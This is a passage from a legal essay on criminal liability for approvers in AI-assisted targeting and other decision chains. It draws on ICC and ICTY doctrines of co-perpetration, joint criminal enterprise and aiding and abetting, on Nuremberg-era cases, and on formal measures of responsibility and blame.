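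Suppose the commander knows that the caretaker lives in the empty depot, but the adviser wrongly tells him that any former army building remains a military target. On Heller's argument, the commander might not know that he is attacking a civilian object, so the bad advice could lead to his acquittal. The ICC's Elements of Crimes sometimes prevent this kind of defence by requiring only that the accused knew the relevant facts. Clark says there is some doubt about whether the Elements can do that.

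The commander could lose the protection because of a condition in the advice. If the adviser wrote that the attack was lawful "provided the imagery is recent", the commander would have to check whether the imagery was recent. He would also need new advice if he learned something important after the review. Whether the adviser is guilty of assisting a crime is a separate question.

### Relying on a colleague's data check

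No organisation could divide its work if everyone had to repeat everyone else's checks. German courts apply a principle of trust to surgical teams, under which a surgeon may normally assume that the anaesthetist is doing the job properly until something suggests otherwise. Two dissenting judges at Hans's trial similarly thought that he could rely on his orders unless special circumstances gave him cause to investigate.

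The analyst could reasonably trust the data officer if the certificate meant that someone had checked the age of each record, and the data officer had the time and skill to do so. If it meant only that the database had loaded without errors, and the analyst knew that, he couldn't reasonably treat it as proof that the depot was still in use.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 is the closest real precedent. NATO aircraft killed three people there after US intelligence mistook the embassy for a Yugoslav military procurement agency. The *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, by a committee that reviewed the bombing for the ICTY, explains that an intelligence officer had located the agency with a technique that gives only approximate positions. Before the strike, reviewers checked the target's coordinates against information an analyst had entered in a database, a process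 the committee called circular.

The committee concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible when officials of another agency had given them wrong information. Amnesty International (2000) reported that the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted the committee's recommendation not to open an investigation. The committee's conclusions help approvers who rely on a colleague's data, but no court tested them, and the committee worked mainly from public documents without interviewing the people involved.

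A CIA officer doubted the embassy target, according to FAIR's *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, a media watchdog's summary of the newspaper's reporting. He had heard that the procurement agency was about 1,000 yards away, and further images convinced him that the building was the wrong one. He raised his concerns with military officials in Naples, who later said that he hadn't made his questions "sound grave enough" to remove the target from the list. The committee found that the problem never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

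The officials in Naples therefore had a weaker claim to have relied on the database than the senior managers did. It is no longer reasonable to carry on as before after a specific warning that comes from someone likely to know and would be quick to check, even if it doesn't prove that there is a mistake. In the military chain, the four-year-old date would be such a warning to an analyst who noticed it.

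Relying on a later check is riskier. Suppose the data officer suspects that the depot's record is wrong but signs anyway, because the operator will see the live video. He no longer believes that the target is valid, only that somebody will catch the mistake. Signing may be reasonable if he tells the operator what to look for. If he says nothing, the operator will probably take his signature to mean that the record is right, and be less likely to look.

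### Relying on a confidence score

If the agent displays a score of 97% beside the depot, the score may measure only how closely the building resembles other ammunition depots. An empty depot would also resemble them, so the score could be accurate without indicating whether the building contains ammunition or a caretaker.

Relying on the score would be more reasonable if it measured the chance that the building was *currently* a military target, and if independent tests on similar buildings had found that about 97 out of 100 with that score were military targets. The approver would also need to know what the system had used to calculate the score, because a score based partly on the target database isn't independent evidence that the database is correct.

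Old data can make even a well-tested score misleading. Suppose the 97% applies only if the record is current, but half of all records this old are wrong, and a wrong record means the building is no longer military. The chance that the depot is a valid target is then 0.5 × 0.97, or about 49%.

An approver who knows how old the record is and that the score ignores its age can't reasonably rely on the 97%. A test report showing that the system performs badly in that district, or a run of wrong strikes on buildings with similar scores, would also end the protection. But the warning must reach the approver. If the army sends the test report only to the engineers, the analyst may still be relying on the score in good faith.

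### When everyone relied on someone else

These rules can leave nobody guilty. The analyst trusted the data officer, the commander trusted the analyst and the lawyer, and the operator trusted the commander. After the embassy bombing, the CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six managers, and the United States agreed to pay compensation, but the ICTY prosecuted nobody.

Sometimes that is the right result. If the enemy had emptied the depot the night before and the caretaker had moved in that morning, every approver could have worked carefully and still missed the change. In the original chain, however, the data officer certified the database without reading the date. He had no earlier check to rely on, though his colleagues may have had good reasons to trust his signature.

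The usual reply is that a commander can delegate the work of verification but not the duty. The ICTY committee said that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. A commander who relies on certificates should therefore have some reason to think they are reliable. A spot check might be enough. If one record in ten in a large database were out of date, checking 20 at random would find at least one of them about 88% of the time.

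A commander who never made a spot check but sincerely trusted an AI system's certificates may have breached the duty to take precautions under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I without intending to attack a civilian. That breach alone wouldn't secure a conviction at the ICC. Rona, who took part in drafting the Elements of Crimes, says the drafters deliberately left out failures to take precautions because they thought the standards too vague for criminal punishment.

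National military law can punish the breach more directly. Just Security points to the American offence of dereliction of duty, which covers service members who wilfully or negligently fail to do what they knew, or should have known, was their duty. A prosecutor would have to prove that checking the dates was the data officer's job and that he culpably failed to do it, but not that he meant to harm anyone. The offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so a civilian contractor who signed the same certificate could not be convicted of it.

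## Joint responsibility through a common plan

A court that judges the six approvers in the military chain one at a time may have to acquit them all. It could treat them as a group only if something joined them in one crime, usually a common plan. If three people agree to rob a bank, the one who waits in the car is guilty of the robbery even though he never touches the money.

International courts have two versions of this rule. The ICC uses co-perpetration, and the ICTY used joint criminal enterprise. Under both, participants are principals, so a staff officer who never leaves his desk can be guilty of committing a crime that soldiers carried out in another town.

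### Co-perpetration at the ICC

The Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime "jointly with another" but doesn't explain how much each of them must do. ICC judges began to fill this gap in 2007, in the Lubanga case. As Coco summarises the decisions since then, the prosecutor has to prove five things:

- The accused shared a plan or agreement with at least one other person.
- Carrying out the plan was virtually certain to lead to a crime.
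- The accused made an essential contribution, coordinated with the others. A contribution is essential if the plan would have collapsed without it and the crime would not have happened.
- The accused had the mental element of the crime and knew that the plan would lead to it.
- The accused knew the facts that gave them control over the crime.

The judges demand an essential contribution because they reason that someone who can wreck a crime by withdrawing shares control of it.

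The plan can have an aim other than committing crimes, as Lubanga's plan to build an army did. Scholars still disagree about how criminal the plan has to be. The members don't need to write it down or discuss it openly, because judges can infer an agreement from the way people act together. In Ntaganda's case, the judges found that he and other leaders of his militia had agreed to drive the Lendu out of the places they attacked.

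The theory failed in the Katanga case. Prosecutors alleged that Katanga and another militia leader, Mathieu Ngudjolo, had planned together to wipe out the village of Bogoro. The court acquitted Ngudjolo in 2012 and convicted Katanga in 2014, but only as an accessory.

Coco describes how co-perpetration could apply to a hypothetical AI weapon that mistakes civilians for fighters. A data analyst hides the system's false positives, a software engineer overrides its safeguards, and a general authorises the strike. If the three are deliberately working together to deploy the system for a criminal purpose, each is a principal. The three resemble an approval chain, except that they know what they are doing and have agreed to do it.

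### Joint criminal enterprise at the ICTY

In June 1992, armed Serbs attacked the Bosnian village of Jaskići and left five men dead. Duško Tadić belonged to the group, but nobody could prove that he had killed any of the five, and the trial judges acquitted him of their murder. The appeals judges convicted him in 1999. They held that he had joined a plan to drive non-Serbs out of the region and could foresee that somebody might die.

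The judgment distinguished three forms of joint criminal enterprise, which differ in what the accused must have intended or foreseen.

| Form | What the accused must have intended or foreseen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Intended the planned crime, as the other members did | Officers agree to kill prisoners, and one of them fires |
| Systemic | Knew of an organised system of mistreatment and intended to further it | Staff keep a brutal detention camp running |
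| Extended | Intended the planned crime, could foresee that someone might commit a further crime, and willingly took that risk | Tadić and the deaths in Jaskići |

The Kvočka case concerned the systemic form. Miroslav Kvočka was a police officer who worked in the guard service at the Omarska camp in Bosnia, where guards and visitors beat, raped and killed detainees. The trial judges thought that a person could contribute significantly to such a camp merely by helping it to run more smoothly. This standard covers much ordinary administrative work, because most of that work consists of keeping things running smoothly.

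Radoslav Brđanin was president of the Crisis Staff of the Autonomous Region of Krajina, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Radoslav Brđanin*, and he was far from most of the crimes. In 2007, the appeals judges in his case held that a member's contribution doesn't have to be necessary or substantial but must at least be significant. They also held that the people who physically carry out a crime don't have to belong to the enterprise, provided that a member uses them to carry out the common plan.

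Prosecutors still have to prove that link. After the fall of Srebrenica in July 1995, a unit called the Scorpions killed six Bosnian Muslim men near Trnovo. According to the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Popović et al* (2015), the appeals judges found too little evidence connecting the unit to any participant in the plan to murder the men of Srebrenica, and reversed three officers' convictions for those six deaths. *ICTY upholds Genocide Convictions in Srebrenica Case* (2015), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the connection between the defendants and the killers the most critical part of the judgment.

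The connection might be easier to prove with an AI agent, since a log can record who started the agent and who approved its targets. If the agent is only a weapon, the member who launches it carries out the attack, and the others can be responsible for what that member did. So members of a common plan can be jointly responsible even when a machine performs the last step, as long as at least one human member commits the crime.

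### How paperwork became a contribution

The trial of seven Bosnian Serb officers and police commanders over Srebrenica shows that a person can be a principal with little physical involvement in the crime. The ICTY's *Judgement Summary for Popović et al* (2010) describes two common plans, one to murder the men of Srebrenica and one to force the Muslim population out of Srebrenica and nearby Žepa. Two staff officers at army headquarters, Radivoje Miletić and Milan Gvero, took part in the second plan.

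That plan originated in Directive 7, which the Bosnian Serb president Radovan Karadžić issued in March 1995. In it, he ordered an army corps to make life in the two enclaves unbearable. He also called for "the planned and unobtrusively restrictive issuing of permits" to limit supplies to the population and the UN troops, so part of the crime was to be carried out through an approval process that looked normal.

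Miletić, who was in charge of operations and training, drafted the directive. The trial judges didn't determine how much of the wording was his. They thought it was enough that he knew the final text well and had helped put the plan in writing. He also had a role in the procedure for aid convoys, collected reports from units in the field, and passed information to the army's commander, Ratko Mladić, and to Karadžić. The judges found that all these acts together amounted to a significant contribution.

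On appeal, Miletić disputed his role in approving aid convoys. The appeals judges replied that the trial judges had never found that he approved them, only that he took part in the notification procedure. They also dismissed his argument that the trial judges had ignored evidence that he was just doing his normal and legitimate job. A person can therefore contribute to a common plan without having the power to approve anything, and doing a routine task is no defence for someone who uses it to further a crime.

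Gvero was responsible for moral, legal and religious affairs, and he contributed to the plan mainly through what he said. On 10 July 1995 he told the media that the army was fighting Muslim terrorists and not attacking civilians or UN troops. The next day he gave a UN general a similar false account and threatened serious consequences if NATO continued bombing. The judges accepted that the press statement was not in itself criminal, but found that he made it to delay any international action that might obstruct the plan.

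Miletić and Gvero were principals because they also shared the plan's aim. Vinko Pandurević, a brigade commander, did more than they did to make the expulsion possible, by taking part in the assault on Srebrenica. He knew about the criminal objective in Directive 7, but the judges weren't satisfied that he intended to carry it out, so he was only an accessory to the expulsion. He also knew that his subordinates were helping with the murders and failed to intervene, but the appeals judges reasoned that this didn't compel the conclusion that he shared the killers' intent.

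An AI equivalent of Directive 7 could be the written goal that a commander gives an agent. Suppose he instructs it to rank targets by how many civilians each strike would drive out of the district, and hides this behind a list of supposed ammunition depots. An engineer who wants the district emptied and turns the goal into software settings would be much like Miletić. A press officer who shares the aim and assures journalists that the agent only strikes depots would resemble Gvero. An operator who has read the instruction, dislikes it and starts the agent anyway would be more like Pandurević. An analyst who sees only the list of depots doesn't know about the plan, so he can't be part of it.

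### Essential, significant and substantial

International courts use three different words for how much a person must have contributed to a crime.

| Required contribution | Where it applies | Meaning | Status of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Co-perpetration at the ICC | The crime would not have happened without it | Principal |
| Significant | Joint criminal enterprise | It helped the plan in a way that mattered, even if the plan could have succeeded without it | Principal |
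| Substantial | Aiding and abetting under customary law | It had a substantial effect on the crime | Accessory |

Oddly, a principal in a joint criminal enterprise may have done less than an accessory, whose contribution must be substantial, because the Brđanin judges held that a significant contribution can be less than substantial. The principal's shared intent is supposed to make up for the smaller contribution. Neither "significant" nor "substantial" has a numerical threshold, and judges mostly decide by looking at everything the accused did, which is difficult when an approver only signed once.

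### Measuring one approval

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern devised a way to measure how far an outcome depended on one person. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, call the result a degree of responsibility and define it, for anyone who was a cause of the outcome, as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person. Anyone who was not a cause scores 0.

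The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, any one of the six could have changed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each of the six scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five others would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

An approval chain in which everyone must approve, such as the military chain, works like an election that requires a unanimous vote. Any of the six approvers could have stopped the strike by refusing to sign. No other change is needed, so k is 0 and each approver scores 1. The scores add up to six, so they aren't shares of the blame, and adding a seventh compulsory approver wouldn't reduce anyone else's score.

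Now suppose that the army has three analysts and requires any two of them to approve a target. All three approve the depot. If one had refused, the strike would still have gone ahead, but either of the other two could then have stopped it by refusing as well. So k is 1 for each analyst, and the score is 1/2.

In the third chain, the checks guard against different dangers. A hospital's agent orders a drug to which the patient is severely allergic, at a dose that would kill anyone. One pharmacist should catch the allergy and another should catch the dose, but both fail. The patient would have survived only if both checks had worked. Correcting the dose alone would not have saved her from the allergy, and suppose that catching the allergy alone would have led the agent to substitute a similar drug at the same fatal dose. Either pharmacist's failure becomes decisive only after one other change,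 so each scores 1/2, provided that the two dangers would have killed her at the same moment.

The score could be different if the allergic reaction killed the patient before the dose could. Chockler and Halpern discuss an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Billy scores 0 because his rock broke nothing. The pharmacist who missed the dose might also score 0, although she was just as careless as her colleague.

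| Chain | Other changes needed (k) | Score for each person | Essential contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six must approve, and all do | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Two of three must approve, and all three do | 1 | 1/2 | Doubtful |
| Two checks must both work, and both fail | 1 | 1/2 | Doubtful |

No court uses these scores, but they show a weakness in the ICC's test. Someone whose score is 1 could have prevented the crime by withdrawing, which is very close to what the ICC means by an essential contribution. With three analysts, the strike would have gone ahead if any one of them had withdrawn. An army could therefore make every analyst's approval inessential by adding one spare analyst, even if all three were knowingly targeting civilians.

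The fact that no single approval was essential would be a poor reason to acquit the analysts. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a test by the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Any two approvals were sufficient, and each was necessary to its pair, so all three analysts caused the strike under this test. In the Lubanga case, Judge Adrian Fulford criticised the ICC's test, arguing that the Statute doesn't require an essential contribution and that judges shouldn't have to speculate about what would have happened without the accused. The ICTY's standard avoids this problem because a contribution can be significant even if somebody else would have supplied it.

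Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what a person believed beforehand. It is the average of the person's responsibility scores across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and no one knows which, the marksman who has it scores 1 for responsibility and the others score 0. But each had a one-in-ten chance of holding it, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

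The same calculation helps explain why approvers can feel almost innocent. Suppose the data officer sees a 5% chance that the depot's record is wrong and, if it is, a 90% chance that somebody else will catch the mistake. His degree of blame for the death is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. All six approvers could reason this way, although each one's degree of responsibility is 1.

He may be too confident in the others. Anthropic's testers had a 13.6% chance of catching an error. If each of the other five had the same chance and checked independently, all five would miss an error about 48% of the time. His degree of blame would then be about 0.024, nearly five times as high. It would rise to 0.24 if he had also read the date and learned that half of all records that old are wrong. Chockler and Halpern point out that a lawyer might ask a court to use what a person should have known instead of what they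 believed. That choice would affect the data officer's degree of blame far more than the number of people who signed.

Their definitions deliberately leave out intentions. A spy who adds the depot to the list to kill the caretaker and an analyst who adds it by mistake both score 1.

### Why an ordinary approval chain has no common plan

Each approver in the military chain easily meets the test for an essential contribution, because the strike needed every signature. The approvers also share a plan in the everyday sense, to attack the military targets on the list, but that plan is lawful and no one meant it to include the caretaker's home.

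A prosecutor might cite the Lubanga case to argue that a common plan can have a lawful aim if a crime is virtually certain to result from carrying it out. But Lubanga's plan was certain to produce a crime, whereas a long target list with a known error rate is certain only to produce mistakes. A mistaken strike is a war crime only if somebody has the required mental element, and the common plan can't supply that element.

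It would make little difference if every approver knew that the others never opened the folders, because even a shared habit of carelessness isn't an agreement to attack civilians. Shared recklessness might not be enough even if all six had read a damning audit and decided together to carry on, because the basic form of joint criminal enterprise requires an intent to commit the crime.

The case would be different if the commander wrote to the analyst and the data officer that families had moved into several old depots and that the depots should stay on the list, and both replied that they agreed. The three would then have a common plan, and each would have made an essential contribution to it. The reviewer, the legal adviser and the operator would still be outside it unless they knew about the agreement and joined it. A prosecutor investigating an approval chain should therefore look for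 contact between the approvers, because the signatures alone show only that each person did the next step in a procedure.

### Using the extended form against developers

If developers and officers never agreed to the crime that occurred, a prosecutor might try the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, which covers crimes outside the plan. Elliot Winter examined this possibility in a 2021 article on software developers and autonomous weapons. A developer who joined a criminal plan could be liable if the weapon did something worse than the members had agreed to, provided the further crime was a natural and foreseeable consequence.

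Coco has several objections, some drawing on Winter's own discussion. The extended form still requires a common criminal plan, and developers, officers and operators may know very different things about a weapon. Developers may also have finished their work years before anyone used the weapon. The more unpredictable the system, the harder it is to prove that they could foresee a particular crime.

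Judges decide separately for each participant whether that person could foresee a crime outside the plan, as they did for Miletić and Gvero. Soldiers murdered some of the men who had gathered at Potočari, near Srebrenica, and the plan to remove the population did not include those killings. The trial judges held, by a majority, that Miletić could foresee them because he had a broad view of the operation. They weren't satisfied that Gvero could, although both men served at the same headquarters and joined the same plan. A court would have to ask the same question about each developer, and the answer might depend on whether that developer had read the incident reports.

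Coco's most important objection is that a crime outside the plan must actually occur. At Potočari, people committed murder, but if a machine does something that no human intended, there may be no further crime for the developer to share responsibility for. Suppose a developer and a commander agree to destroy civilian homes while the owners are away, and the weapon kills a family that stayed behind. Both are guilty of the attack they planned. To convict them of murder as well, a court would have to find that one of the humans had the mental element of murder, because it can't find that element in the weapon.

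The extended form also has weak legal support. The Rome Statute doesn't mention it, and Coco doubts that many countries have adopted it in their laws on international crimes. From 2010, judges at the tribunal for the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia refused to apply it because they found that it had not been part of customary law in the 1970s. The ICTY nonetheless continued to apply it and upheld Miletić's conviction under it in 2015. The UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar rule in English law in 2016, holding that foreseeing a crime is only evidence of intending it.

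Scharf and Bazzy describe an article by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake that goes further than Winter. It uses the extended form to argue for strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of a mental element, so taking part in an AI-assisted military system could be enough to convict. Scharf and Bazzy reject this argument because the extended form still requires that the accused could foresee the crime. The ICTY's cases support them, since the judges also asked whether Miletić had willingly taken the risk.

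### "Digital co-perpetrators"

Scharf and Bazzy propose a different solution for decision-support systems such as Lavender. They would treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator", like a gang member whom prosecutors name but don't charge. People who knowingly relied on the system would be guilty as accessories. They don't think this requires giving software legal personality.

The ICC convicted Katanga, who helped to supply weapons and organise an attack, because he knowingly contributed to a group's crimes. Drawing on this case, Scharf and Bazzy argue that programmers, purchasing officers and commanders can contribute to a system of violence in a similar way, and that holding them liable would remove the advantage of staying ignorant about how the system works.

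The comparison fails on its most important point, intent. The fighters who attacked Bogoro were people who meant to kill civilians, and Katanga knew it. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intent, so calling it a co-perpetrator doesn't provide the guilty principal that an accessory needs. The provision under which the ICC convicted Katanga also refers to a "group of persons" with a common purpose, and Coco doubts that it can easily cover a system acting without clear human direction. At times Scharf and Bazzy compare the software to Katanga himself, which would make it the accessory.

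They are also unclear about the mental element. In places they require a knowing contribution, but elsewhere they would include people who "should have known" that a system bypassed legal safeguards. Requiring knowledge would still largely protect people who remain ignorant, while "should have known" is a negligence standard, which the ICC's general rule on intent and knowledge excludes.

Treating the agent as a digital co-perpetrator would add nothing to the analysis of the original military chain, because the agent had no criminal purpose and the approvers didn't know that the record was wrong. If one of them had deliberately used the agent to kill the caretaker, that person would be an ordinary principal, and the agent would be the weapon.

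### How sentences have differed by role

Joining a common plan makes someone a principal, but members of the same plan can receive different sentences. The Srebrenica sentences covered nearly the whole range available to the judges. The table gives the final sentences, except for Gvero, who died before the appeals judges could decide his case. The ICTY published the final sentences in its summaries and in *Appeals Chamber upholds convictions of five senior Bosnian Serb officials*.

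| Defendant | Role | Main basis of conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vujadin Popović | Corps security chief who organised killings | Member of the plan to murder | Life |
| Ljubiša Beara | Security chief at headquarters and a driving force behind the killings | Member of the plan to murder | Life |
| Drago Nikolić | Brigade security chief who joined later | Member of the plan to murder; accessory to genocide | 35 years |
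| Radivoje Miletić | Staff officer who drafted and coordinated | Member of the plan to remove the population | 18 years |
| Ljubomir Borovčanin | Police commander who failed to protect prisoners | Accessory, and superior of some killers | 17 years |
| Vinko Pandurević | Brigade commander | Accessory, and superior of some killers | 13 years |
| Milan Gvero | Staff officer who misled the media and the UN | Member of the plan to remove the population | 5 years |

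Gvero was a principal but received a much shorter sentence than Borovčanin and Pandurević, who were mainly accessories. The crimes were very different, since Gvero was not convicted of any killings. Pandurević had also disobeyed orders by opening a corridor through which thousands of men escaped, and the appeals judges acknowledged that this saved lives. They added several convictions but left his sentence at 13 years.

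The ICC's sentences don't follow a simple ranking either. The Statute sets no lower sentencing range for accessories, although Scharf and Bazzy say that being an accessory carries a lower penalty. Katanga received 12 years as an accessory to murder and other crimes, while Lubanga received 14 as a co-perpetrator in the recruitment and use of child soldiers. Ntaganda, whose convictions included murder, rape and persecution, received 30.

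If the approvers in a military chain had agreed to empty a district of civilians, their signatures wouldn't help judges decide who was most responsible, because each signature would have been equally necessary. Judges would have to consider who devised the plan, who knew its full extent and who kept it going. They could also take rank into account, but only once. The appeals judges reduced Miletić's sentence from 19 years to 18 partly because the trial judges had counted his authority twice, first in assessing how serious his crimes were and again as an aggravating factor. A commander whose approval mattered because of his rank could raise the same objection if a court added years for that rank.

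## Officials, advisers and suppliers who assist a crime

An approver who never joins a common plan can still be guilty as an accessory if they sign knowing that someone else in the chain is using the approval process to commit a crime. American and British courts developed much of this law between 1946 and 1949, in trials of German diplomats, staff officers, lawyers and businessmen, many of whom had worked only at desks.

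### "No objections" at the German Foreign Office

In March 1942 the SS asked the German Foreign Office whether it objected to the deportation of 1,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz, and two days later asked to add 5,000. The embassy in Paris had no objection, and on 20 March the Foreign Office told the SS that it had none either. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the state secretary, and Ernst Woermann, who ran the political department, initialled the reply. Weizsäcker added that the police should select the people to be deported.

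An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried both men in the Ministries case. In its *Judgment* (1949), the tribunal accepted that neither had devised the deportation programme or privately approved of it. It asked whether they knew about the programme and had helped it in any substantial way.

Woermann argued that his initials meant only that he saw no valid political reason to object. His own witness, a veteran of the ministry, reluctantly testified that an official who initialled a draft outwardly approved it, whatever he thought in private. Weizsäcker argued that the ministry's opinion couldn't have prevented the deportations. The judges found this hard to accept, because the SS had asked for that opinion. They were willing to assume that neither man knew Auschwitz was a death camp, but both knew what had happened to the Jews of Poland, the Baltic states and Russia. Once the SS had asked for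 objections, Weizsäcker had a duty to raise them, and he could not perform it by "saying or doing nothing".

Weizsäcker also said he had stayed in office to help the resistance to Hitler and work for peace. The judges believed him but held that his motives could only reduce his sentence, because nobody may consent to murder in the hope of getting rid of the chief murderer later.

The tribunal convicted both men over the deportations from France, but it did not hold them responsible for everything they handled. It did not treat receiving the minutes of a meeting about deportations as a crime. In 1938 they had put off British and American diplomats who wanted to discuss Jewish emigration, and the judges excused this because they were only repeating a decision the foreign minister had already made. Weizsäcker had also pressed Hungary's envoy about Hungarian Jews in 1942. But Hungary gave way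 only after German troops entered the country in 1944, when he had left the ministry, and the judges acquitted him on that point.

The reasoning is weakest on causation, because the judges never found that an objection would have stopped the trains. One of the three judges, Leon Powers, dissented. Causation would be easier to prove in the military test chain, because the agent can't start until everyone has signed. A legal adviser in that chain who knowingly cleared an attack on civilians would have contributed to the crime more clearly than Weizsäcker did.

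### Staff officers who draft or pass on orders

In the High Command case of 1948, another American tribunal decided when a staff officer shares the guilt for a commander's order. It held that he isn't guilty merely because he failed to stop the order, since he has no command authority. But he commits a crime if he turns a criminal idea into a military order, or personally makes sure the order reaches the units that will carry it out.

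The judges were more lenient towards field commanders who passed on orders from above. Headquarters routinely forward a great many orders, often without the commander seeing them. A commander was guilty only if the order he passed on was criminal on its face or he knew it to be criminal.

Rudolf Lehmann, the head of the German armed forces' legal department, drafted an order in 1941 that stopped military courts from trying Soviet civilians for offences and allowed troops to shoot suspects without trial. The idea was Hitler's, but Lehmann put it into a workable legal form, and the tribunal sentenced him to seven years in prison.

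An officer who merely forwards a list of supposed ammunition depots to the operator is not criminally responsible unless he knows what is wrong with it. An engineer who knowingly turns a commander's plan to attack homes into settings for an AI agent is in a position much closer to Lehmann's. He can be guilty even if he dislikes the plan, because he has made it possible to carry out.

### Officials who apply unlawful law

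The defendants in the Justice case of 1947 were judges, prosecutors and officials of the German Ministry of Justice. Most argued that they had applied their country's law. The American judges replied, in effect, that the law was part of the crime, and asked whether each defendant had consciously taken part in a government-organised "system of cruelty and injustice". They convicted ten men and acquitted four.

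Franz Schlegelberger, who ran the ministry for more than a year, was the most senior of them. According to Famous Trials, an online archive of trial histories, the judges concluded that he "loathed the evil that he did". They still convicted him, because he had signed criminal orders and because a man of his standing lent the regime credibility by staying. In 1941 a court had sent a Jewish man to prison for hoarding eggs. Hitler wanted the man dead, and Schlegelberger handed him to the Gestapo for execution.

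An approval stage for an AI system could have the same defect as Schlegelberger's ministry. Suppose a statute allows the police to detain anyone an AI system scores as a security risk, and the score depends mainly on ethnicity. A reviewer might conscientiously confirm that each person meets the statutory criteria. If he knows how the score works and what happens to the people detained, his care in applying the statute is no defence.

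### The owner, the deputy and the technician

Tesch & Stabenow, a Hamburg pest-control firm, sold Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin. The SS used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the manufacturer sent the gas directly to the customer, so the firm's role in supplying it was largely to accept orders. The prosecution said that deliveries to Auschwitz had reached nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

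A British military court tried three men from the firm in March 1946, including its owner, Bruno Tesch. A former bookkeeper testified that he had seen Tesch's report of a meeting at which officers proposed killing Jews with prussic acid, the main ingredient of Zyklon B. According to the bookkeeper, Tesch had offered to train SS men to do it, but Tesch denied everything.

No witness could say that Karl Weinbacher, Tesch's deputy, had known about the killings, so the prosecution relied on his position. He ran the firm for about 200 days a year, and Tesch said in a statement now at The National Archives in London that all incoming orders went through Weinbacher. The judge advocate, a lawyer who advised the court, left the court to decide whether a man who earned a commission on profits would have watched the figures. Weinbacher's counsel answered that killing people took far less gas than killing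 insects, so the orders need not have looked suspicious.

Joachim Drosihn, the firm's senior technician, had visited several camps and said he had told Tesch he had seen things there that were contrary to human dignity. But the judge advocate advised that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries to Auschwitz, no knowledge of them could make him guilty. The court acquitted Drosihn. It sentenced Tesch and the other defendant to death, although Tesch's lawyer had argued that the SS would have achieved its aims without him. Drosihn later returned to the firm as a partner, according to an exhibition text by Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017).

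The court gave no reasons for its verdicts, so the judge advocate's summing-up is the best guide to them. It suggests that a supplier's employee must have had some influence over the supply to be guilty. An engineer who merely hears that a customer is misusing the company's software would probably be in Drosihn's position, but not one whose signature the company needs before it can release an update to that customer.

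In the Ministries case, by contrast, the tribunal refused to convict Karl Rasche, a director of the Dresdner Bank, for loans to enterprises that used slave labour, even if he knew how they would use the money. It compared a bank that sells credit to a merchant who sells any other commodity. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the Zyklon B verdicts, since Tesch was also a merchant selling a commodity with a lawful use. Perhaps the judges thought money was further removed from the crime than poison. AI software could be closer to the loans if the customer uses it to run a payroll, or to the poison if the customer uses it to choose whom to kill.

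### The modern test for aiding a crime

In Coco's summary of the test that the ICTY and similar tribunals developed, the help must have a substantial effect on the crime, and the helper must know that it assists a crime. The helper doesn't need to have agreed anything with the perpetrator and can be far from the crime in place and time. A failure to act can also count as help if the helper had a duty to act.

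The helper must be aware of the crime's essential elements but doesn't have to share the perpetrator's intent. Someone can aid genocide without wanting to destroy a people, provided he knows that the perpetrator wants to. The helper also doesn't need to know exactly which crime will follow. ICTY judges held that it was enough to be aware that somebody would probably commit one of several crimes, if one of them then took place. If an officer lends trucks to a militia, expecting it to use them for either deportations or executions, not knowing which is no defence.

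The prosecutor also doesn't have to prove that the crime would have failed without the help. This defeats the argument Tesch's lawyer made about the SS, and an approver's argument that the army would have found someone else to sign.

### The dispute over specific direction

For about a year, this test also seemed to require that an accessory's acts be "specifically directed" to assist a particular crime. The phrase came from the ICTY appeals judges' 1999 judgment in *Tadić*. Few people paid it much attention until the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff. He had supplied the Bosnian Serb army with weapons, fuel and officers while its troops besieged Sarajevo and murdered the men of Srebrenica. The trial judges sentenced him to 27 years in 2011.

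The appeals judges acquitted Perišić in February 2013 by four votes to one. They held that aiding a crime requires help specifically directed at it, and that a prosecutor had to prove this direction explicitly when the helper was far from the crimes. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing crimes, and Perišić's supplies could have served either purpose. The judges weren't satisfied that he had directed them at the crimes.

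Seven months later, the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected this reasoning in the case of Charles Taylor. While president of Liberia, Taylor had helped to arm rebels who murdered, raped and mutilated civilians in Sierra Leone. The judges held that customary law required only knowing and substantial assistance, and upheld his 50-year sentence.

The ICTY changed its position in January 2014. In the case of Nikola Šainović and other senior Yugoslav and Serbian officials, a differently composed appeals bench held that specific direction had no basis in customary law. The prosecutor then asked the tribunal to reconsider Perišić's acquittal, but the judges refused.

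The dispute over whether help must be specifically directed at crimes affected the case against two Serbian security officials, Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, for years. They had organised and supported armed units in Croatia and Bosnia. Trial judges acquitted them in May 2013, partly because they found that the men's help to the units was not specifically directed at crimes. Appeals judges ordered a new trial in 2015. The retrial judges convicted both men in 2021 of aiding crimes in one Bosnian town and sentenced them to 12 years. In 2023, appeals judges held them responsible as principals, as members of a joint criminal enterprise, and raised their sentences to 15 years.

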